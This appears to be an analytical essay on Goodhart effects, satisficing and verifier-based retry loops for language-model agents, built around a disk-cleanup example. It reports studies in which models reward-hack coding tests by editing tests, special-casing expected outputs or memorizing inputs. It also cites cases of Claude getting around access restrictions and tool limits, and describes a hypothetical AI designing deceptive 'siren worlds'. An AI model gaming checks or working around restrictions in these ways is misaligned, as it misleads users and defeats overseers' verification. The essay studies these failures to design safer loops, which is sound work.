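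*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the tails matter so much. With normal distributions, each further step from the average is much less likely than the last. A result at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A very high estimate therefore most likely comes from a fairly good option with a fairly large error. When the errors have heavy tails, a further step is only slightly less likely, and a very high estimate most likely comes from an ordinary option with a gigantic error. A disk tool that occasionally misreads megabytes as gigabytes would produce such errors.

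Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in reward models, the learned scores that developers use to train language models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. This is some evidence against heavy tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they show that dependence alone can undo the result. In their counterexample, the true values are standard normal. The estimate is exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1 and very noisy for the mediocre ones in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. At a high threshold, almost every option that passes is a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the average true value falls to 0. A designer can't rule this out by checking that the estimates are unbiased.

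### Shrinkage, margins and second measurements

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with "disciplined skepticism" and pull it towards what one would have expected before making it. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that improves prompts for language models by testing variants, uses a standard formula for this:

adjusted estimate = μ + b(û − μ), with b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

μ is the average true value, and τ and s are the standard deviations of the true values and of the error. Combining the measured gains of each winning prompt gave an improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The measurement noise was larger than the real variation between prompts, so b was less than a half and the correction was substantial.

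In the standard normal example, b is one half. An accepted option with an estimate of 2.64 is adjusted to 1.32, which is the average true value of such options. If the agent checks the adjusted estimate against the threshold of 2, the original estimate has to reach 4. The accepted options are then worth 2.21 on average, and 61% of them have a true value of at least 2. But an agent drawing options at random needs about 428 proposals to find one, up from 13 when it checks the original estimate, and the pressure added by the threshold rises from 3.7 to 8.7 bits. When the threshold is demanding, checking the adjusted estimate can therefore push an agent much further from ordinary behaviour than checking the original one.

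Shrinkage is most useful when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. One label, 50, is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 either way and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. An agent that wants at least 48 coins and goes by the labels would judge six boxes acceptable, though five of them hold too few. Shrinkage would leave the exact number alone and pull the other nine towards the average.

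To do this, the agent has to know the average and spread of the true values and the size of each error. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from, and a wrong assumption about them can make the agent overestimate its options. If the agent in the standard normal example assumed that true values had a standard deviation of 2 when it was really 1, it would set b to 0.8 and accept options that appeared to be worth 2.45 on average after the adjustment but were really worth 1.53.

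**An acceptance margin** doesn't require a full prior. The designer sets the threshold above the true requirement, such as requiring an estimate of 120 GB when 100 GB is enough. When all errors are equally large, shrinkage and a margin are equivalent, and in the standard normal example the right margin is 2. When errors differ in size, a single margin is too strict for precise estimates and too lax for noisy ones, so the margin should grow with the size of the error.

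Ben-Haim goes further and proposes choosing the option with the most room for error, measured as (û − t)/s. This is sensible for investments that might fall short. In the server example, where the errors are equally large for every option, an agent following this rule would choose the option with the highest estimate and wipe the disk. A designer can use the margin to decide which options pass without using it to rank them.

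**A second independent measurement** takes more time but requires no prior. The agent remeasures only the options that passed, and the new error is independent of the first. In the standard normal example, the second reading averages 1.32, which matches the average true value of the options that passed. This works only if the agent doesn't use the second reading to select. If it requires both readings to reach 2, the second reading will also tend to be too high. About 2.3% of options pass both, and their true value averages 1.86, compared with 1.67 if the agent used one reading with a margin strict enough to pass the same share.

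The running example shows how differently the remedies can affect harm. In each row, the agent takes the first proposal that passes.

| Rule on the server | Runs that choose G | Average harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact value of at least 100 GB | 0% | 11.4 |
| One estimate of at least 100 GB | 5.3% | 15.1 |
| Average of two estimates of at least 100 GB | 2.5% | 14.4 |
| One estimate of at least 120 GB | 1.6% | 30.3 |

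The margin protects best against freeing too little space, but it doubles the average harm because, like any higher threshold on the server, it mostly rejects the modest options. If drastic options are a concern, it is worth improving the measurements before adding a margin.

### Options shaped to pass

All of these remedies are meant for accidental errors. Armstrong's "siren worlds" argument concerns options that were made to look good. In it, a malicious AI designs possible future worlds, and people inspect them and approve the one they like. The AI's best strategy is to design a siren world, which seems irresistible under inspection but hides as much misery as possible. Armstrong then argues that the problem doesn't depend on the AI, because if siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search through all possible worlds will find them even if nobody designed them.

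Such a search would also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which are the worlds that score highest on inspection. They needn't hide anything sinister, but when everything in a world is optimized for appearance, there is little room left for it to be good. Armstrong therefore preferred to choose at random among the acceptable worlds, or to search through fewer worlds. A search of a thousand random worlds would almost certainly miss the deceptive ones, but it would also miss the good ones. Armstrong guessed that finding those would require searching at least a trillion worlds.

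In the discussion that followed, Armstrong illustrated this with numbers. Suppose 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is deceptive. A random search of 10^101 worlds will contain about ten acceptable worlds, and the chance that it contains at least one deceptive world is about 1 in 10^19. A search of 10^121 worlds will contain about ten deceptive worlds, and one of them will score highest.

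One commenter objected that a smaller search doesn't improve the proportion of good worlds. A random sample of any size has the same mix on average, and the first world to pass has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of being deceptive, however long the search lasts. Armstrong answered that the argument assumed an agent that takes the highest-rated world it finds, and agreed that taking the first acceptable one would work better. Both were right about the selection rule they had in mind, since the risk depends on the length of the search for a maximizer but only on the mix of good and deceptive worlds for an agent that takes the first or a random acceptable option.

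The commenter also doubted that the highest-rated world would be worse than a random acceptable one. If ratings and true worth were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the highest-rated world would be just as good on average, and since people design ratings to track worth, it might well be better. Armstrong replied that ratings and true worth compete for resources. If true worth is the number of apples and the rating is the number of bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

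If, among options that pass the threshold, a higher rating goes with lower true worth, an agent that ranks by rating is safer with a shorter search. Otherwise, shortening the search only gives up good options. Armstrong later made a similar point in *All I know is Goodhart*. If every possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, an agent can do no better than maximize its estimate, so any reason to fear maximizing has to come from some knowledge of which way the error points. Someone who pays a nail factory for straight pieces of metal has that knowledge, because they can foresee that the factory will make many pieces that aren't nails.

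The rarity figures also rest on the assumption that nobody has shaped the options before the agent sees them. Suppose 1% of proposals come from a source that has learned to pass the check, and the other 99% are honest. If 80% of honest proposals pass, as on the server, only about 1.2% of the options that pass come from that source. If one honest proposal in a thousand passes, that share rises to 91%. Drawing at random from the options that pass doesn't help then, since most of them are shaped.

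If some options have been shaped to get high estimates, adding a margin to the threshold makes the problem worse, because it removes options that weren't shaped this way and leaves those that were. Shrinkage assumes that errors average zero, and a reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* doubted that clever manipulation would behave like independent random noise. A second measurement helps if the proposer has had no chance to learn what it measures. Otherwise, as Armstrong warned about adding one filter after another, the search finds options that pass every filter. The same applies to a verifier that only accepts or rejects options. Whoever checks the options therefore needs to find out whether the proposer, or anyone who can influence it, has had access to the estimates or received feedback from them.

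## Retrying until a check passes in language-model systems

Many language-model systems apply the first-found rule as a retry loop. The model, as the proposer, generates a candidate, such as a program, a plan or a written answer. A verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier may be a set of tests, a second language model acting as a judge, or a proof checker. After a rejection the model tries again, often after reading what went wrong, and the loop returns the first candidate that passes. The acceptable set contains whatever the verifier accepts, including some candidates that the user would reject. The number of such candidates depends partly on the false acceptance rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate that is not good enough.

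Some systems generate a fixed number of candidates and then pick one of the accepted ones at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this is just as likely to give a correct answer as taking the first accepted candidate, provided the candidates are independent. In the proof, each candidate has a random arrival time that is unrelated to whether it is accepted, so the first accepted candidate to arrive is a random choice among the accepted ones. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping at the first accepted candidate solved about as many problems as running the whole batch and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

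### The precision ceiling

Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the false acceptance rate. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is

a = τp

and the probability that the verifier accepts it at all is

s = τp + f(1 − p)

The geometric series for first-found selection applies here too, and stopping it after N tries gives

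success after N tries = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and extra tries don't change it. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate within N tries, which approaches 1 as N grows. The probability of success therefore can't exceed a/s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling.

Suppose 5% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and 5% of the wrong ones. Then a = 0.05, s = 0.0975 and the ceiling is 51%.

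| Maximum tries | Returns a correct candidate | Returns a wrong candidate | Returns nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 90.2% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 32.9% | 31.3% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 44.7% | 42.5% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 0.6% |

With a verifier that never accepted a wrong candidate, the loop would succeed 64% of the time within 20 tries and 92% within 50. With a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong candidates and no limit on tries, the loop needs about ten tries on average, which corresponds to 3.4 bits of optimization pressure, and returns a wrong candidate almost half the time. This happens because wrong candidates are 19 times as common as correct ones, so accepting even 5% of them lets through almost as many wrong candidates as correct ones.

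The ceiling therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the verifier. With the same verifier, a model that is right half the time has a ceiling of 95%. False rejections also lower the ceiling. If the verifier also rejected half of the correct candidates, the ceiling in the example would fall from 51% to 34%. False rejections matter most when the agent has few tries. In Iyengar's example, an agent tried to fix real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With a single attempt, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only the patches that a language-model verifier approved solved 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct patches, and the agent could not try again.

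Suppose an option on the server is correct if it frees 100 GB and does at most 1 unit of harm, but the verifier checks only the free space. Options A, B and E are correct and have a combined base probability of 0.75. The verifier also accepts C, D and F, so s is 0.80 and the ceiling is 94%. If someone has already cleared the build files and the logs, A and B no longer free any space, and the ceiling falls to 75%. If the owners also have nothing to release, no correct option is left and the ceiling is zero, but each proposal still has a 5% chance of passing. The loop then does something harmful in 23% of runs with a limit of five tries, 64% with a limit of twenty, and every run if it has no limit.

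### The best number of tries

The ceiling comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Other researchers had hoped that weaker models could match stronger ones by retrying until their code passed its tests. Stroebl and colleagues checked this on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, which have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a solution was correct. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then counted how many of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

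Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the check. In many cases, a weak model therefore can't match a strong one however many times it retries, because the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted solutions are.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized mistakes. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and returning nothing earned 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of tries was often below 10. When a wrong solution lost 4 points, the best number was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At a high enough penalty it was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. For some model families, including Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the best number was much higher when the penalty was low, and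 the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

The formula for a single task doesn't predict a best number of retries. If every task were equally hard, an accepted candidate would be equally likely to be correct on every try, so retrying would be worthwhile either forever or not at all. (In the 5% example, it is worthwhile as long as the harm from a mistake is less than 1.05 times the benefit from a success.) But tasks differ in difficulty, and the model solves the easy ones within a few tries. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, so a late acceptance is more likely to be a mistake.

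The same thing happens on the server. Suppose that in one task out of a hundred, nothing safe is left to delete. The probability that the agent is facing such a task rises from 1% to 52% after three rejected proposals, and to 96% after five. A proposal that passes on the first try is harmful about 6% of the time, compared with 63% for one that passes after five rejections.

Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the wrong solutions that had passed. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests couldn't detect because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list. Across the models, wrong solutions that passed also complied less closely than correct ones with instructions about variable names, comments and line length, which no test measured.

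### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Retrying can reach a higher accuracy with a stronger model because more of its candidates are correct, but the tests also catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Using samples released by Stroebl and colleagues, Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that the original HumanEval tests accept. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and rose almost perfectly in step with accuracy across 17 models.

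This is consistent with the earlier result because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass. For example, if the weaker model solves 10% of problems and the stronger one 90%, false acceptance rates of 1.5% and 31% would make about 12% of the weaker model's accepted solutions wrong, but only 3% of the stronger model's.

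A retry loop is risky on problems that the stronger model can't solve. If its wrong answers pass 31% of the time, a loop of five tries will return one 84% of the time. At the weaker model's rate of 1.5%, that falls to 7%. Real rates vary a lot from problem to problem, and the models in this comparison are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the difference.

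If a verifier gives scores, the designer can correct for a larger model's wrong answers passing more often by setting a separate threshold for each model. A pass-or-fail test doesn't allow this correction. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama 3.1 model under 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of them. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

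Adding verifiers reduces false acceptances only if the verifiers make different mistakes. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A majority vote raises the highest success rate that retrying can reach only if it improves the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances, and it worsened that ratio on 61% of the MATH-500 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

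Some systems drop the threshold and submit the candidate with the highest score, which makes them maximizers over the batch. Using a combined score from many verifiers, this method solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for judge-based selection. On GPQA it solved about 43%, while a single judge call got 46% to 49%. Taking the top score improves accuracy only if the highest-scoring candidates are correct more often than the average candidate that passes the threshold. Iyengar recommends using a small labelled sample to check whether the highest scores still go to correct answers.

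*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more recently how much depends on selection. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a perfect selector choosing among all the attempts on the leaderboard would solve 98.9% of tasks. The paper's own verifier, which averages over the scores a model might give instead of taking the most likely one, reached 86.5%. Ordinary judges gave two attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, which leaves the choice to a tie-break.

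### Retries that learn from the check

So far each try has been an independent draw. In most coding agents it isn't, because the agent reads the failed tests and revises its work. Let a_k and s_k be the values of a and s on try k. The probability of returning a correct candidate then becomes

success after N tries = Σ a_k × (1 − s_1)(1 − s_2)…(1 − s_(k−1)), summed over k from 1 to N

The ceiling is now the average of a_k/s_k over the tries, weighted by how often the loop stops at each one. Feedback raises the ceiling if revised candidates that pass are correct more often than first candidates that pass, and lowers it if the model mostly gets better at passing the check. In the 5% example, if the false acceptance rate rises by 5 percentage points after each failure while the share of correct candidates stays the same, the success rate levels off at 23% instead of 51%.

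Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this problem directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for coding tasks from two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. In one task, for example, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. No correct solution can pass the altered tests, so every pass is a false acceptance, which Zhong and colleagues call cheating.

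GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, and 54% of those with two tests that contradicted each other. On shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered test. Some models edited the tests, although they were told not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, created objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted how many times the test called a function so that it could return different results for the same input.

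Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. On tasks made impossible by contradictory tests, it raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Feedback therefore helps on balance when impossible tasks are rare. If one task in a hundred is impossible, then at these rates feedback adds about 60 passes on ordinary tasks for each additional cheat on an impossible one, though some of those passes may also be wrong.

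Being able to read the test may lead models to cheat more than repeated failure does. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after failing to pass legitimately, but newer evidence from Ghosh (2026) doesn't support this. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh ran three recent Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version of these tasks, with up to three submissions each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In all 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, the final code contained a special case written to fit the altered test. Half of the cheats appeared by the model's fourth turn, and 16 were already in the first version of the code, before the model had run any test. The number of failed test runs in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. This was an exploratory analysis of short, single-function tasks, but if its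 explanation is right, limiting the number of tries won't prevent this kind of false acceptance.

The same gap appears on longer projects, even when the tests contain no contradiction. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a visible set of tests that checked features one at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a table of memorized test inputs.

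Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it must also include honest mistakes, such as failing to connect two features. The distinction matters little for a retry loop, because the loop stops once the visible tests pass in either case. More search didn't close the gap, and with Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps as the agents kept adding fixes for individual tests.

Some of the shortcuts listed in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) come from outside the code. In one, an agent searches the web for the exact wording of the benchmark problem and finds the published solution. The resulting code may well be correct, but passing the check is then no evidence that the agent could do the next task.

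### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the nearest thing to a perfect verifier, and Stroebl and colleagues treat it as one. If Lean accepts a proof of a formal statement, the statement is true, so retrying can continue for as long as the budget lasts without lowering the quality of what comes out. (Lean has had a bug that let through invalid proofs, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions, but such bugs are rare enough that a designer should look for mistakes elsewhere first.)

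The more likely error is in the formal statement. A program checks that the proof establishes that statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the user intended. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 gives an idea of how often the formal statement differs from the intended one. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

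Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the easier one, someone has already translated the theorem correctly into Lean, and the AI only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, without gaps or extra axioms. Such a proof establishes the theorem even if it differs from the written proof. In the harder task, the AI also translates the definitions and the theorem, and it could change their meaning until the code passes, just as a coding agent can edit a test to make it pass.

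Retrying a proof doesn't correct a statement that misrepresents the original question, because every try is aimed at the same statement. If the model may revise the statement between tries, retrying makes a mismatch more likely, because an easier statement is more likely to be proved. The designer should therefore finalize the statement before the first try and have someone who understands the subject compare it with the original question.

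### Setting up the loop

A retry loop needs a limit on tries, and the rates from a trial run are enough to set it. On the server, a loop with three tries finds a passing option 99.2% of the time when safe options exist. When none exist, it does something harmful in 14% of runs. Raising the limit to twenty adds less than one percentage point to the success rate when safe options exist, but raises the risk of harm to 64% when they don't. If mistakes are serious, the limit should also fall as tasks get harder, rather than rise as it usually does, because options accepted on late tries are then less reliable.

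**Hidden tests** guard against candidates that the model has fitted to the visible tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, though the models could still write code to fit the tests. A designer can keep most of the performance and most of the protection against cheating by giving the model one set of tests to work with and running a second, hidden set once, after the loop has finished. If the model gets another try after failing a hidden test, the hidden tests become part of the feedback, and with enough tries some wrong candidate will pass them too.

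In the 5% example, a hidden check with the same error rate and independent mistakes would raise the ceiling from 51% to 95%. Iyengar's findings about judges make independence a strong assumption, so the hidden check should differ in kind from the first, such as tests of combined features or a person reading the code.

The verifier's error rates go out of date when the model changes. Iyengar recommends measuring them again each time on a set of tasks with known answers, and used 32 samples per task in most experiments. The ceiling is then the share of accepted answers that are correct. The sample has to come from the model that will run. When Iyengar forecast the success of a pool of coding agents from a few of the oldest ones, every forecasting method was badly off because the later agents were much stronger. The set should also include some tasks with no solution, since ordinary tasks can't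 show what a loop does when no correct answer is available.

Letting a model report failure gives the retry loop another way to end. Zhong and colleagues let models submit a phrase asking for human help, which stopped the run at once. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so a designer has to test the option on the model in use. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control".

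Workarounds aren't limited to tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Neither behaviour requires a retry loop, so the cases are only indirect evidence about stopping rules. But in both, Claude met an obstacle and found another way to continue, and an agent that can end its run only by succeeding will face more such situations.

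The wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. When Ghosh added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", Sonnet's cheating fell from 22 of 60 impossible tasks to 1, with no measurable loss on ordinary tasks. Telling the model that the session was being recorded reduced the number to 6. Ghosh tested these sentences only on Sonnet, and they may stop working if later training rewards passing the tests regardless of how the model does it. In a small pilot with Qwen3.5-4B, the prompt forbade editing the tests and told the model to say so if they couldn't all pass. The model reported failure in all 12 runs.

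A loop should also prompt the model for a report when the check passes. Ghosh's harness prompted each model to report what it had changed and what the user should know, and the reports disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Sonnet and Opus produced 52 of these cheats, and their output never mentioned the special case before that prompt.

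## Choosing uniformly at random, and what counts as one option

A retry loop returns whichever passing candidate the model happens to produce first. A designer can remove the influence of order by having the agent draw at random from the whole acceptable set S, with the same probability for each of its |S| members:

p(x) = 1/|S| for x in S, and 0 otherwise

Under this rule, how far an option exceeds the threshold doesn't affect its chance of being chosen. An option that frees 900 GB has the same chance as one that frees 105 GB, so the agent has no preference among acceptable options that a more powerful search could push to an extreme. In the simulated market where the first offer usually won, a business would gain nothing by answering faster, provided the agent waited for all the offers. The agent can follow this rule without a complete list of S by drawing uniformly from the full set of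 options until one passes. The formula for random proposals then gives every acceptable option a probability of exactly 1/|S|.

On the server, each of the six acceptable options has a probability of 1/6, and the expected harm is

(0 + 1 + 100 + 60 + 0 + 1,000) / 6 = 193.5

This is about a fifth of the harm a maximizer does, but 17 times the harm (11.4) done by an agent that takes the first passing proposal from a sampler of ordinary behaviour. This agent wipes the disk one time in six, compared with one time in 200 for people. If it faced the same choice every week, it would more likely than not wipe the disk within four weeks. Its optimization pressure is little indication of this danger, because at 1.58 bits it is hardly more than the 1.51 bits of an agent that always clears old build files and does no harm.

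### Ten ways to wipe a disk

There are many ways to wipe a disk. Someone can format it, overwrite it with zeros or delete everything on it, and each method has variants. Suppose the agent's list contains ten such commands as separate options. All ten pass, so the acceptable set grows from 6 members to 15, and the probability of wiping the disk rises from 1/6 to 10/15, or 2/3. The expected harm becomes

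(0 + 1 + 100 + 60 + 0 + 10 × 1,000) / 15 = 677.4

The optimization pressure has risen to 4.56 bits because the list has changed. The server, the threshold and the selection rule are the same as before.

Listing the options differently can raise or lower the result. In the table, an agent that draws a merged entry then chooses uniformly at random among the options inside it.

| How the list describes the options | Entries | Chance of wiping the disk | Expected harm |
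|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As in the running example | 6 | 16.7% | 193.5 |
| Ten ways to wipe the disk | 15 | 66.7% | 677.4 |
| Ten ways to clear old build files | 15 | 6.7% | 77.4 |
| A, B and E merged into "tidy up" | 4 | 25.0% | 290.1 |
| C and F merged into "delete in bulk" | 5 | 10.0% | 122.2 |

The fourth row shows that merging similar options doesn't always improve the list. Merging A, B and E, which have nearly the same effect on users, reduces the harmless options from three entries out of six to one out of four.

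Anyone who can add entries to this agent's list of options can make one more likely to be chosen by entering it several times. The order of the options has no effect, so a business gains nothing by answering first, but it could submit the same offer ten times. Duplicates can also arise by accident, such as when a language model proposes one drastic plan in several wordings and the agent counts each wording as a new option.

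### Actions, plans, policies and outcomes

Even after duplicates are removed, an option could be either an action or an outcome. Suppose wiping the disk would delete 80,000 files totaling 900 GB, and the agent may delete any of them. One agent chooses among actions. It deletes randomly chosen files one at a time until it has freed 100 GB, which is about a ninth of the total and takes about 8,900 files. Another agent chooses among outcomes, picking uniformly at random from all sets of files whose deletion would free at least 100 GB. Unless a handful of files take up most of the disk, almost every such set contains about half of the files, so this agent deletes around 40,000 files and frees about 450 GB.

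A third agent chooses among plans and treats each sequence of commands as a separate plan. Wiping the disk takes two commands, and asking the owners takes 50. If the commands could run in any order, there would be 2 plans for wiping the disk and 50!, or about 3 × 10^64, for asking the owners, so this agent would practically always ask the owners.

Policies add another ambiguity, because a policy specifies what to do in every situation, including those that never arise. If the agent counts policies separately even when they differ only in situations that never arise, there are as many policies that wipe the disk as policies that ask the owners. If it counts such policies as one, very few wipe the disk, because a wiped disk leaves few decisions to make.

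When options vary continuously, the probabilities depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the agent can free any amount from 100 to 900 GB. If it draws uniformly in gigabytes, the probability that it frees more than 400 GB is 500/800, or 62.5%. If it draws uniformly on the square root scale, which runs from 10 to 30, the probability is 50%. On a logarithmic scale it is 37%. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the square root to make the same point about probabilities, and adds that renaming the members of a finite set does not cause this problem. In a finite list, the probabilities change when options are split or merged.

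### Bertrand's chord

This problem also arises in philosophy for the principle of indifference, which holds that alternatives are equally probable if one knows no reason to favour any of them. The principle concerns belief rather than action, but like a selection rule, it requires someone to say what the alternatives are.

The standard example comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, and then pick a random chord. How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? It is longer exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. Bertrand gave three answers:

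- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall evenly on the circumference. The chord is longer if the other end lands on the third of the circumference between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, pick a point evenly along it, and draw the chord at right angles through that point. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick the midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. A circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

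According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that the distribution stays the same when the circle rotates. All three answers meet this condition, but so does any other probability from 0 to 1.

### Attempts to fix the grain

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that the problem has one answer after all. It doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them. If orientation doesn't matter, the density of midpoints depends only on their distance r from the centre. If size doesn't matter either, that density must be a multiple of r^(q−2) for some constant q, which makes the probability of a long chord (1/2)^q. Requiring that position not matter gives q = 1 and a probability of 1/2. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the results agreed with this answer.

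Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three symmetries can produce each of Bertrand's answers. The effect of shifting the circle depends on how the chord was made. A straw on the floor crosses the shifted circle along a different chord, but a chord drawn from a chosen point on the circumference would move with the circle. Throwing straws therefore confirms the answer only for chords made that way. Symmetry helps even less on the server, because wiping the disk and clearing old build files have nothing in common except that both pass.

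For continuous options, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes that two statistical principles, due to Jeffreys and Bernardo, each give a distribution that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. They apply to the parameters of a statistical model, where the data show how easily two parameter values can be told apart, but a set of plans has no such data.

Another approach is to look for a privileged level of description. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) applies indifference at the level where the randomization actually happens. For an agent, this always gives definite probabilities, because the designer decides what the random number selects, but it doesn't tell the designer what it should select. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* reports that the philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to variables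 that explain the others. On the server, commands cause outcomes, so this seems to favour counting commands, which is how wiping the disk reached a probability of 2/3. A finer description isn't automatically better. *Counting arguments* points out that spreading probability evenly over every orientation in which a die could come to rest predicts dice that balance on their corners.

A third approach gives more weight to options with shorter descriptions. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. With these weights, splitting an option into several versions hardly changes its total weight. For example, specifying one of ten ways to wipe the disk takes about log₂ 10 = 3.3 extra bits, so each version gets about a tenth of the original weight.

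But the total is stable only up to a constant factor that depends on the language of the descriptions. This factor matters little when a learner has plenty of data to correct its starting weights, but an agent choosing among six options has no such data. As a crude stand-in, suppose each command on the server adds one bit. The agent then deletes the backups 66% of the time and wipes the disk 33% of the time, for an expected harm of 398. If each command adds eight bits, the agent deletes the backups almost every time, and the expected harm falls to 103.5. In both languages, the drastic options get most of the weight because they take few commands.

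In simple models of repeated observations, requiring a rule to treat all categories alike and still hold however the categories are regrouped leads to Haldane's prior. *On Universal Prediction* rejects this prior as far too confident, because after a run of identical observations it gives a probability of 1 that the next will be the same. The statistician Peter Walley instead works with a set of priors. The equivalent for an agent is to calculate its behaviour under several reasonable lists of options and report the range.

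### Turner and Tadepalli's theorem

Turner and Tadepalli, whose satisficer follows the uniform rule, ask which kinds of outcome it tends to choose across many different goals. In their model, an option c is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and u lists the utility of each outcome. The expected utility is the product c·u. For any group of options X, the probability that the agent chooses from X is

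Satisfice_t(X, C | u) = |X ∩ S| / |S|, where S = {c in C : c·u ≥ t}

and it is 0 if no option passes.

The paper's example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The threshold for a good enough outcome is 3.

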